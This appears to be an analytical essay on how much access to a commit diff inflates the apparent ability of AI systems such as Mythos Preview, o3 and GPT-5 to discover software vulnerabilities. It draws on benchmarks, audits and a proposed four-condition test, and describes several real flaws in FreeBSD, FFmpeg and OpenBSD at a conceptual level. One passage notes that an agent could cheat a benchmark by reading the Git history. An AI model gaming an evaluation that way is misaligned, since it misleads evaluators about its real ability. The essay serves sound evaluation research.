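*CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) contains 15 Python vulnerabilities of this kind. They came from an average of 3.1 commits each, spread over 21 to 1,342 days. The static analysers Semgrep and Bandit flagged something relevant for two of the 15 when run on the contributing commits one at a time, and for four when run on the complete code just before the fix.

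These results are weaker evidence about commit scanning than they seem. The tools missed 11 of the 15 flaws even when given all the code, often because they have no rule for detecting a missing check. In one application, more than 200 network endpoints lacked a permission check, but the tools reported only a minor problem with a hard-coded key. Majumdar also selected vulnerabilities whose commits looked harmless individually, which almost guarantees a low score for scanning one commit at a time. He did not test language models, which might be better at noticing missing checks.

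### A change somewhere else

FFmpeg's H.264 video decoder splits each frame into numbered slices and uses a table to record which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, and programmers used 65,535 to mean "no slice", but the slice counter can go higher. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the decoder mistakes an empty position for part of the last slice and writes outside its memory.

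Carlini and colleagues date the mistake to the 2003 commit that introduced the decoder, but say it only became a vulnerability when someone refactored the code in 2010. A scan in 2003 could have found the mistake, but it had no security consequences then. To find the vulnerability in 2010, a scan would have had to connect the refactoring with a seven-year-old assumption about a number that no normal video reaches.

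Changes elsewhere can also block an exploit by accident. A kernel developer wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that the Copy Fail exploit didn't work on Linux 6.1 because someone had removed part of the file-passing feature from that version, apparently unintentionally. If another developer had restored the feature, the commit would have looked like a routine repair but made the machine vulnerable.

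The AI Cyber Challenge counted old flaws that a diff made reachable, so its delta scans covered them. A tool that reports only mistakes in the changed lines will miss these flaws.

### Outside the source code

A program can become vulnerable without anyone changing its code. Most programs use libraries written by other people, and a commit that updates a library may change only a version number, while the code that changed is in another repository. If nobody commits an update, the program keeps the old version's flaws. Kumari gives the example of Netty, a networking framework, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*. Netty's May 2026 release fixed 12 known vulnerabilities, but not all applications that use Netty received the fixes automatically.

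Build options also affect how easily flaws can be exploited. Compilers can add a guard value that reveals when a function has written past the end of an array. FreeBSD used a setting that adds the guard only to functions with arrays of characters. `read_name` has such an array, so it would have been protected. Mythos Preview found an overflow in FreeBSD's file-sharing server, but the array held integers, so the function had no guard. A commit could weaken this setting for a whole project by changing one word in a build file, which would make flaws in many functions it didn't touch easier to exploit.

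Attackers can also add malicious code without committing it to the repository. Kumari recounts that in December 2024, attackers broke into the build environment of Ultralytics, a Python project for computer vision, and inserted malicious code into the packages that users download. A scan of the project's source commits would have missed that code.

A scan of commits also doesn't cover how administrators configure a program. One of five flaws in the web server NGINX that became public in November 2026 is exploitable only if the administrator uses three particular settings together, according to Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root* (2026). An administrator who already uses two of them can expose the server by adding the third, without any commit to NGINX. Users may also be running a release that lacks a fix already present in the main version. A scan of the main version would miss these "backport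 gaps", and *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into them.

### Imports and squashed features

When a project imports a large body of code in one commit, the diff marks every line as new, which doesn't help in deciding where to look. The FreeBSD flaw seems to have arrived this way. The code checked only that the data from a network packet was no more than 400 bytes, then copied it into a space with room for 96. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, FreeBSD imported the code in 2008, a year after MIT had fixed the same flaw in its own version. The mistake is easy to spot in a ten-line diff but much harder to spot among thousands of new lines that other people wrote and presumably tested.

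Features developed in-house can cause a similar problem. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* found that the commits that introduced vulnerabilities were much larger than the fixes, and that many were features developers had written as several patches and then squashed into one. A tool that reviews each patch as it arrives reads less code at a time, but may miss how the patches combine.

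### How AI systems choose where to look in old code

Without a diff, a system needs another way to select files. Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure with Mythos Preview:

1. The model rates every file in the project from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5.
2. Separate agents start on the highest-rated files, each focusing on a different one. Their instructions amount to little more than a request to find a vulnerability.
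3. Each agent reads code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and either submits a report with a proof or says that it found nothing.
4. Another agent checks whether each report is real and important enough to pursue.

The file containing `read_name` would get a high rating because it handles messages from strangers, regardless of when anyone last changed it.

Other teams gave their systems more direction. Mozilla's engineers used "a mix of human judgement and automated signals" to point theirs at particular files and functions in Firefox, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. TechRadar reports that the security company AISLE used an AI system that assigned priority scores to possible threats in OpenSSL.

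The discovery of Copy Fail depended on a strong hint. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, already suspected that passing file data to the encryption routines might be dangerous. The instructions for Theori's scanner, Xint Code, limited it to the kernel's encryption code and stated that ordinary programs could supply pages from read-only files. The scan took only about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most severe finding, but Lee had done much of the work of choosing which code to scan beforehand. Xint says its platform worked more independently on NGINX, finding four of the five flaws "without human guidance", as quoted in iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug*.

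### Fifteen, 20 and 27 years

The following table lists flaws of known age that the software's developers have acknowledged or patched. A scan limited to the most recent year of commits would have covered none of the individually dated flaws.

| Software | System that found it | Age when found | Effort, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Claude Mythos Preview | 27 years | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
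| OpenSSL (three flaws) | AISLE's system | 25 to 27 years | – |
| Firefox, XML processing | Mozilla's AI pipeline | 20 years | – |
| FreeBSD | Claude | 17 years | Several hours, hundreds of files |
| FFmpeg | Claude Mythos Preview | 16 years | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
| Firefox, `<legend>` element | Mozilla's AI pipeline | 15 years | – |
| PHP | GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost 15 years | 12 days from start of audit |
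| NGINX, HTTP/2 | Xint and other teams | About 11 years | – |
| Linux, Copy Fail | Xint Code | 8 or 9 years | One hour, with a human hint |
| Linux (59 bugs) | Microsoft's MDASH | Over 8 years on average | Two people, three months |

The costs for OpenBSD and FFmpeg cover whole searches, which also produced other findings. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

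The maintainers' records support several of these entries. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) lists the OpenSSL vulnerabilities published in January 2026. AISLE says that its system found all 12 and that three dated from 1998 to 2000. F5, which maintains NGINX, patched the five flaws there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX* reports that the two HTTP/2 flaws date from 2015 and 2020, and Hacktron's *nginx2root* lists two others from even earlier versions.

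The PHP entry was not a zero-day in the sense used here. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying flaw since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit or fix it. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with the FreeBSD entry, but flyingpenguin argues that an earlier model found the flaw first. FreeBSD's advisory credits Nicholas Carlini "using Claude", which doesn't establish which model found it.

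The same critic argues that the find was "retrieval" because MIT's 2007 fix was in the model's training data. That is plausible but unproven. If it's true, the model recognised a known flaw in a second codebase, which is useful to FreeBSD's users but weaker evidence that the model can discover new flaws.

### What gets onto the list

Old flaws are much more likely to appear in such a table than new ones. A 27-year-old bug makes a good headline, and Mozilla describes its own choice of examples as "somewhat arbitrary". The systems also searched entire codebases, where most code is old. When a tool catches a flaw the day after a programmer introduces it, the flaw often gets no CVE number or press coverage.

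Patching also limits which vulnerabilities can be described publicly. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, and the company could describe only a small fraction. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But most of the findings had not had any human review, as the title of Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* indicates, so their typical age is not yet known.

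The 59 Linux bugs are probably the least biased entry, because their average age covers the whole batch. Microsoft's researchers reported them to the kernel's developers, who had merged 38 fixes when Zhang (2026) described the work in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* gives the average age as over eight years, with three bugs older than 20. If the ages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of eight years, about seven of the 59 would be less than a year old, and there would be about a 45% chance that at least one was introduced in the last 30 days.

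That average is nearly twice the mean lifetime of known kernel vulnerabilities, and about four times the 2.1-year average for kernel bugs of all kinds in PC Gamer's *After testing over 125,000 Linux bugs*. The comparison is rough, because MDASH searched only some parts of the kernel. Still, the gap is what you would expect if many flaws had sat in the code undiscovered for years, and it suggests that commit scans miss an even larger share of vulnerabilities than the published lifetimes imply.

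### One full audit, then the commits

People who favour commit scanning might accept all of this but reply that a project should clear its backlog of old flaws once with a full audit, then scan changes to stop it from building up again. Mozilla comes close to this position. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's claim that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Mozilla also plans to scan patches as they arrive and expects this to work at least as well as its scans of individual files.

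The arithmetic favours the plan, up to a point. Take the earlier project with 500 live flaws and 10 new ones a month, and suppose an audit finds 80% of the flaws, leaving 100. If people go on finding the remaining flaws at the usual rate, the number changes as follows:

| After the audit | Flaws after one year | Flaws after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No commit scanning | 186 | 381 |
| Scans catch half of new flaws | 132 | 206 |
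| Scans catch all new flaws | 78 | 30 |

Commit scanning is much more valuable here than in an unaudited project, because a year's new flaws now outnumber the old ones. But scans that catch half of the new flaws still let the total double in five years. In this model, scans must catch at least as large a share of flaws as the audit did, here 80%, to keep the total from rising above 100.

An audit also leaves most of the other gaps open. Someone auditing FFmpeg in 2009 could reasonably have dismissed the slice-numbering mistake as harmless, and the next year's refactoring would have made it dangerous. The last step of Anthropic's procedure discards reports that are technically correct but unimportant, so it could discard a similar bug today. A project could reduce this risk by keeping a list of dismissed bugs and giving it to the tool that scans later commits. Each large import would need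 its own audit, and somebody would still have to check the libraries, build settings and configuration.

### When a better model arrives

The plan also assumes that the first audit finds most of the existing vulnerabilities. Firefox is the clearest evidence against that. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Two versions later, Mozilla fixed 271 more that Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high severity. The first search found less than 8% of the combined total. The change of model may not explain the whole difference, since Mozilla was also building a better system around it and the second search may have been larger. Either way, a project that treated the first search as its one full audit would have missed most of these bugs. Mozilla says it still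 hasn't found all the old ones.

In June 2026, the startup depthfirst reported 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, some dating to 2003, after spending about $1,000 on computing (AI Central, *Examine Your Assumptions*). Anthropic had already searched the same code with Mythos Preview but was still disclosing many of its findings privately, so some of the 21 may have been flaws it had found and not yet published.

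Findings in OpenSSL offer some support for the idea that old flaws run out. AISLE claims to have found 20 vulnerabilities over three releases, with three in the first, 12 in the second and apparently five in the third. The first two batches included moderate and high-severity flaws, while everything in the third was low severity. This could mean that serious flaws are becoming scarce, but three batches from one company are limited evidence.

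The NGINX findings give mixed evidence about how many flaws remain to be found. Several teams found the same two HTTP/2 flaws at about the same time, which would be unlikely if there were a huge number of flaws that current systems were equally likely to find. But only Xint reported the other three. Cybernews reports in *Major flaws discovered in web server powerhouse NGINX* that NGINX had already published 26 new vulnerabilities in 2026 before this batch, compared with two in all of 2025. The searches that found those 26 had missed all five of these flaws.

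A project would therefore do better to repeat the full audit whenever a much stronger model becomes available, and scan commits in between. The computing for a search of FFmpeg or OpenBSD costs $1,000 to $20,000, which many projects can afford. Repairs may be the greater burden. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort. The number of CVEs fixed per Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500, and one maintainer called his team "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. In April, the developer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for old hardware that hardly anyone uses, which would remove its flaws without anyone having to find them.

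## How much does the diff inflate apparent discovery ability?

To find a flaw without help, a system has to examine the right region of the code, recognise the flaw there, and confirm it, for example with an input that crashes the program. The chance that one run finds a particular flaw is

P(find) = P(region selected) × P(flaw recognised there) × P(flaw confirmed)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A diff raises the first probability to nearly 1, because the search starts at the changed lines. If nothing else changes, the diff multiplies the success rate by 1 divided by the system's own selection rate.

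Suppose a system recognises and confirms 40% of the flaws in code that it examines:

| Selection rate without a diff | Success without a diff | Success with a diff | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 40% | 20 times |
| 20% | 8% | 40% | 5 times |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 2 times |
| 90% | 36% | 40% | 1.1 times |

A test that always supplies the diff would give all four systems the same score.

The selection rate depends on the flaw as well as the system. A run that reads 20,000 lines of a million-line program has a 2% chance of covering `read_name` if it picks code at random. If it picks only from the program's 100,000 lines that handle network messages, the chance is 20%. For a flaw in a file that a searcher would see no reason to open, the chance is close to zero and the inflation is very large.

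An average over many flaws can hide this. Suppose half the flaws in a test are in obvious places, where the system selects 90% of them and then recognises and confirms 60% of those it selects. The other half are in obscure places, where the figures are 2% and 20%. The system finds 40% of all the flaws with diffs and 27% without them, so the overall inflation is only a factor of about 1.5, even though it is a factor of 50 for the obscure flaws.

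Repeated runs also shrink the apparent gap. A system that finds a flaw in 2% of runs has a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 50 independent runs, compared with nearly 100% for a system that finds it in 40% of runs. But the first system still needs 20 times as many runs on average to find the flaw (50 compared with 2.5).

### Other kinds of help

A diff can also make a flaw easier to recognise, because it shows what the author removed, such as the length check in `read_name`. If a system recognised the flaw 80% of the time from the diff and 50% of the time from the function, the inflation at a 5% selection rate would be 32-fold instead of 20-fold. But a diff doesn't always raise the selection rate to 1, because the faulty code may be in another file, as with Copy Fail.

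Most tests also reveal, in effect, that there is a flaw to find. The 40% above applies to diffs that contain a flaw, but a tool that scans every commit must also read the many that don't. At the kernel's rate of one vulnerable commit in 218, the tool's chance of finding a flaw in an average commit is 40% divided by 218, or 0.18%. An unaided run that finds one particular flaw 2% of the time is about 11 times as likely to succeed, and in a large program it could find many other flaws too. Reading a commit should cost less than searching a codebase, which offsets some of this difference. The diff gives a 20-fold advantage only if somebody has already made sure that it contains a flaw, as benchmark builders do.

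People can supply part of that knowledge by filtering the commits first, as Project Zero did for Big Sleep. If a filter removes 80% of commits without losing any vulnerable ones, the share that introduce a vulnerability rises from one in 218 to about one in 44 of the remaining commits. Any report of the results should then attribute some of the success to the filter.

New code has also had less testing, so it still contains flaws that fuzzers and reviewers would soon find. Suppose a system recognises and confirms 40% of new flaws but only 20% of the flaws that have survived for years in old code. With a 5% selection rate, it would find 1% of the old flaws unaided. Its 40% success rate on diffs would be 40 times higher, with a factor of 20 due to selection and a factor of two due to the old flaws being harder.

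Finally, most tests come with a program that already builds and a harness that accepts inputs. These mainly help with confirmation, but a harness also shows where input enters the program, which narrows the search. Getting old software to build is itself hard. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to build and run the test suites of about 1,200 candidate projects and versions. They lost about 400 at that stage, mainly because the agent couldn't fix compilation errors, couldn't find the tests, or changed the build scripts too much.

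### The same flaw in 3,300 lines and 12,000

To measure how much any of this help contributes, researchers need to vary it while keeping the flaw the same. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, did so with a flaw he had found by hand in ksmbd, the kernel's file-sharing service. The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning that ksmbd sometimes frees the memory that describes a logged-in user and then keeps using it.

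Heelan sent the code to OpenAI's model o3 in a single request, with no tools. In one version, he included the code that handles one type of request from a client, along with the functions it calls. In the other, he included the handlers for every type of request. He ran each version 100 times:

| | One handler | All handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,300 | 12,000 |
| Tokens per run | About 27,000 | About 100,000 |
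| Runs that found the flaw | 8 | 1 |
| Tokens read per find | About 340,000 | About 10 million |

With 3.6 times as much code, the model succeeded one-eighth as often and used about 30 times as many tokens per vulnerability found. The factor of eight is very uncertain because the model succeeded only once on the larger version. Its 95% confidence interval runs from barely above 1 to several hundred.

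Neither version included a diff, and both contained the flaw, so Heelan had already selected the code to search. He also told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, and he followed the function calls just deep enough to include all the code needed to understand this one. The drop must therefore come from the model recognizing the flaw less reliably in a longer input. This suggests that a short input helps in addition to pointing the model to the right region. Models released since early 2025 may handle long inputs better.

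But while reading the larger version's output, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in the code that logs users off. The smaller version covered only logging on, so it probably wouldn't have led him there. A diff restricts a search in the same way, making some flaws easier to find but excluding others.

### Small models on an isolated function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the functions that contained two of the flaws Mythos Preview found. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding vulnerabilities, so he has an interest in showing that the choice of model matters less than the system around it.

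For the FreeBSD overflow described earlier, he gave eight models the vulnerable function and told them that its data came from the network. All eight found the overflow in a single request, including the cheapest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens.

A reader then pointed out that one of these models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired function. Fort tested seven of the models on both the vulnerable and repaired versions, most of them three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 20 runs and the repaired version in 13 of 19. Three models flagged both versions every time, so their answers did not depend on whether the length check was there. Only one model was right in all six of its runs.

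As with JITVUL's pairs, a test that used only the vulnerable functions would have overstated the models' recognition rates.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models worked out the complete chain of mistakes, and another called the code "robust to such scenarios". A diff could not have inflated most of these models' success rates on this flaw by much, because they couldn't recognise it even when given the right function.

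Fort states that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Mythos Preview had to find these functions in whole codebases, but Anthropic's procedure helped by assigning each agent a file to start from. Fort's work therefore doesn't show that Anthropic greatly exaggerated what Mythos could do, though *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that sceptics widely cited it as evidence of this.

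Fort's better argument is that cheap models can avoid the selection problem by reading everything. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a scan that takes about a minute per file and handles 100 files at once, which covers a thousand-file codebase in about ten minutes. The selection rate is then 100% without a diff. The hard part is then separating real flaws from false alarms. If the model raised a false alarm on 10% of files, one real flaw among a thousand files would come with about 100 false reports. Scanning three-file diffs would produce about one false report every three scans. In such a system, a diff would mostly save work for the people or models that check the reports.

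### CyberGym's four levels

CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, varies the help on a much larger scale. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, took 1,507 vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz in 188 projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. It always receives the vulnerable source code and can try inputs on a program that is ready to run. Each level adds something:

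| Level | What the agent also receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long |
| 2 | The list of function calls in progress when the program crashed |
| 3 | The fix, as a diff, and the repaired source code |

Only level 3 includes a diff, and it shows the fix rather than the commit that introduced the flaw. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes levels 2 and 3 as leaking parts of the solution. The level 1 description is also a generous hint, because it usually mentions the flaw's approximate location, type and cause.

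GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, so the description roughly tripled its success rate. In May 2026, the same model solved 11.6% at level 1 in Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, an independent version of the test.

If the description had only told the agent where to look, this would imply that GPT-4.1 found the right region about a third of the time without it. That seems far too high for codebases with a median of 387,491 lines. One explanation is that each task comes with a particular program to crash, which rules out code that the program doesn't use. Another is that the flaws GPT-4.1 could solve were mostly in obvious places, like the easy half of the flaws in the earlier example. The description also made the flaws easier to recognise and trigger, so the location alone must have raised the success rate by less than a factor of three.

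The level 0 rate also understates what the agent could find, because an input that triggered a different flaw usually did not count. Wang and colleagues tested discovery more directly by running agents on the latest versions of 431 projects, with no known flaw to look for. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and level 1 scores have risen since. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the best systems solved about 20% of tasks at the benchmark's release in June 2025. Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%. depthfirst notes that most companies still publish only level 1 results. A system that succeeds 90% of the time with a description could succeed 5% or 80% of the time without one, so we can infer very little about selection from these scores.

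The CyberGym scores may also be somewhat too high. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined a run in which Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% at level 1. When they counted only inputs that triggered the intended flaw, the score fell to 78.8%. In one task involving HarfBuzz, a text layout library, the model triggered a flaw in a different part of the code from the intended one. The input passed because the repaired version also happened to fix the unintended flaw. Ding and Wu relied partly on a language model to decide which flaw each input had triggered, and they say that someone should check these decisions independently.

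### Hints about location alone

CyberGym's description mixes the location with other information, but *AgentCyberRange* (2026) separates them better. It contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications, and the agent attacks each application from outside without seeing its source code. At level 0, the agent receives only the application's address. At level 1, it also learns which pages contain vulnerabilities, but not what kind they are.

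At level 0, the six agents found between 3% and 16% of the flaws per attempt on average. Knowing the pages raised success by as much as 21.8 percentage points. That gain would multiply the best agent's success rate by 2.4, or the weakest agent's by about eight. Agents failed mostly because they explored too little. GPT-5.5, the best agent, found 35% of the flaws two steps from the starting page but only 11% of those six steps away.

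Repeated runs also can't fully replace a hint. GPT-5.5 found an average of 16% of the flaws per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of finding each flaw, three attempts together would have found about 41% of them. They found 28%, so the agent kept missing many of the same flaws.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tests selection in source code more directly than experiments in which an attacker probes web pages. The agent can read an entire repository but is told only the general type of weakness to look for, and it has to name the files that contain it. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 290 repositories, according to *Antares* (2026), which describes models trained to find such files.

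The best system had an F1 of 0.229, measured against the files that the developers changed in their fix. If its precision and recall were about equal, it named roughly 23% of the right files, which would correspond to inflation by a factor of a little over four. An agent that opened the right file but saw nothing wrong would not have named it, so the agents may have selected the right code more often than they reported it. The benchmark also includes the repaired version of each repository, where the correct answer is to name no file.

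Some agents have trouble finding the vulnerable code even with a description. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the text of a public security advisory and asked them to identify where an attacker's input enters the program and where it does harm. The best combination of model and agent software got both right for at least one path in seven of the 31 hardest advisories. The same model with different agent software did so in three, so the selection rate depends on the agent software as well as the model. *VulnGym* also includes subtasks that supply one or both places, which helps show at which step an agent fails.

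Knowing the location seems to matter much less for repairs. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), one agent repaired 49 of 230 vulnerabilities when it was given the location and 43 when it had to find the location itself, which took about 60% more tokens. An agent asked to repair a vulnerability already knows that one exists. Similarly, agents in *CyberGym-E2E* had to find, prove and patch 920 vulnerabilities, and they were good at patching but much worse at finding and proving.

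The tests that measured discovery with and without a hint gave these ratios:

| Test | Help that varied | Increase in success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | Description of the flaw | About 3 times |
| AgentCyberRange, largest gain | Which pages are vulnerable | 2.4 to 8 times |
| Heelan, o3 | Less surrounding code | 8 times, very uncertain |

None of these experiments compared results with and without the commit that introduced the flaw, so they give only a rough idea of the effect of a diff. The AI Cyber Challenge used such diffs, but it planted different flaws in its delta scans and full scans. It seems plausible that a diff inflates apparent discovery ability by a factor of two to ten for a typical flaw in a program that comes with a harness. The factor could be much higher for a flaw in an obscure part of a large codebase with no harness.

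The factor probably also changes as models improve. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, though some of the tasks involve known vulnerabilities. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's newest model solved 39% of the hard tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. If unaided success keeps rising while success with hints is already near its ceiling, the factor must shrink.

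### Why the help may not matter

Commits to open-source projects are public, so defenders and attackers looking for vulnerabilities can read them. From that point of view, a test that withholds the diff imposes an artificial handicap. Human researchers also read commit histories, and a vulnerability they find in a recent change counts as much as one in decades-old code.

The diff therefore doesn't inflate a claim such as "this system catches 40% of the vulnerabilities in new commits". The inflation comes from applying the 40% to something else. In the earlier project, 490 of the 500 live flaws are in old code. Applying the 40% to those flaws would suggest that the system can find 196 of them, but with a selection rate of 5%, one run per flaw would find about ten. A government that used the 40% to estimate how many old flaws an attacker could find with the same system would overestimate by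 a factor of 20.

The argument from public commits also has limits, because an outside attacker can't read the commits of closed-source software, and commits are of little use when a project imports thousands of lines at once.

A test with hints could still rank systems correctly if aided and unaided ability rise together. Wang and colleagues argue this for CyberGym. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 at level 1 and also found about three times as many zero-days without help. Two models are not much evidence, and the argument gets weaker as level 1 scores approach 100% and stop separating the best systems. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how many flaws a system could find on its own.

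### A test that would measure the inflation

The test needs flaws whose introducing commits people have checked by hand, since automatic tracing so often picks the wrong one. The flaws should also have become public after the models' training data ends. For each flaw, the agent would work on the version of the program right after the vulnerable commit, with the same budget, under four conditions:

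1. It receives the codebase alone.
2. It receives the codebase and the diff that introduced the flaw.
3. It receives the codebase and a list of the functions that the commit touched, but not what changed in them.
4. It receives the codebase and a harmless diff from the same project.

The difference between the first two conditions measures the inflation. The third shows how much of it comes from the location alone and how much from seeing the old code next to the new. The fourth shows whether any starting point would have helped, the question Project Zero left open about the SQLite flaw.

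The testers would have to remove the Git history from all four conditions. Otherwise an agent in the first condition could list the latest commit and get the answer. Whether an agent would think to do this is worth testing, but in a separate experiment with a few hundred later commits on top of the vulnerable one.

The test also needs ordinary commits, so that the agent can't do well by flagging everything. At the kernel's rate, 200 vulnerable commits would require 43,400 harmless ones. Since the agent sees one commit at a time, the testers could run it on a random sample of 2,000 harmless commits and extrapolate. If the agent found 40% of the flaws and raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless commits, its precision at the kernel's rate would be about 16%, by the earlier formula. The testers should tell the agent that most commits contain no flaw. For the conditions without a diff, the repaired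 version of each program can serve as a control, but people would have to check any alarms, because the program may contain other undiscovered flaws.

Scoring should require a proof of concept and a check that it triggers the intended flaw. If the agent finds a different real flaw, testers should count it separately, because that is a different kind of success and happens more often when the agent searches without a hint.

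The agent's logs would show which functions it opened, so the testers could measure the selection rate. Suppose the agent opened the right function in 30% of runs without the diff but found the flaw in only 2%. Then its main problem would be recognising or confirming the flaw, and better file selection could at most roughly triple its success rate.

A small test would give an imprecise estimate. If an agent found 80 of 200 flaws with the diff and four without it, the estimated inflation would be a factor of 20, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to 54. Running the agent ten times per flaw would narrow the interval, but less than testing ten times as many flaws would, because runs on the same flaw tend to fail together. Ten runs per flaw under all four conditions would total 8,000. That would cost $16,000 at the roughly $2 per task that Wang and colleagues spent on their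 2025 agents, or $160,000 at $20 per run, which is still small compared with what AI companies spend on evaluation and training. Finding 200 recent flaws with reliably identified introducing commits might be harder than paying for the runs.

### What a report of discoveries should state

Companies will go on announcing vulnerabilities that their systems have found in real software, where nobody can rerun the search under four conditions. A reader could still judge most of these announcements if they included the following:

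- What the system received at the start, including any diff, commit message, description or type of flaw to look for.
- Who chose the project, the commits and the files, and how many candidates they discarded.
- Whether people supplied a working build, a harness, sample inputs or extra checks such as assertions.
- When each flaw entered the code, and whether the system started from the commit that introduced it.
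- How many runs the search took, including the failures, and what they cost in total.
- How many reports the system produced, and how many the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities.
- What other tools or people had already searched the same code, and how recently.
- Whether a fix or a description of the flaw was public before the model's training data ended.

Heelan's blog post comes close to this standard. He published his prompts, explained how he chose the code, counted the failed runs, and estimated about one real finding for every 50 false ones. Carlini and colleagues gave the number of runs and the total cost of their OpenBSD search. OpenAI's announcement about the 1.2 million commits scanned by Codex Security gave too few of these details for readers to tell how much the result depended on the diffs.
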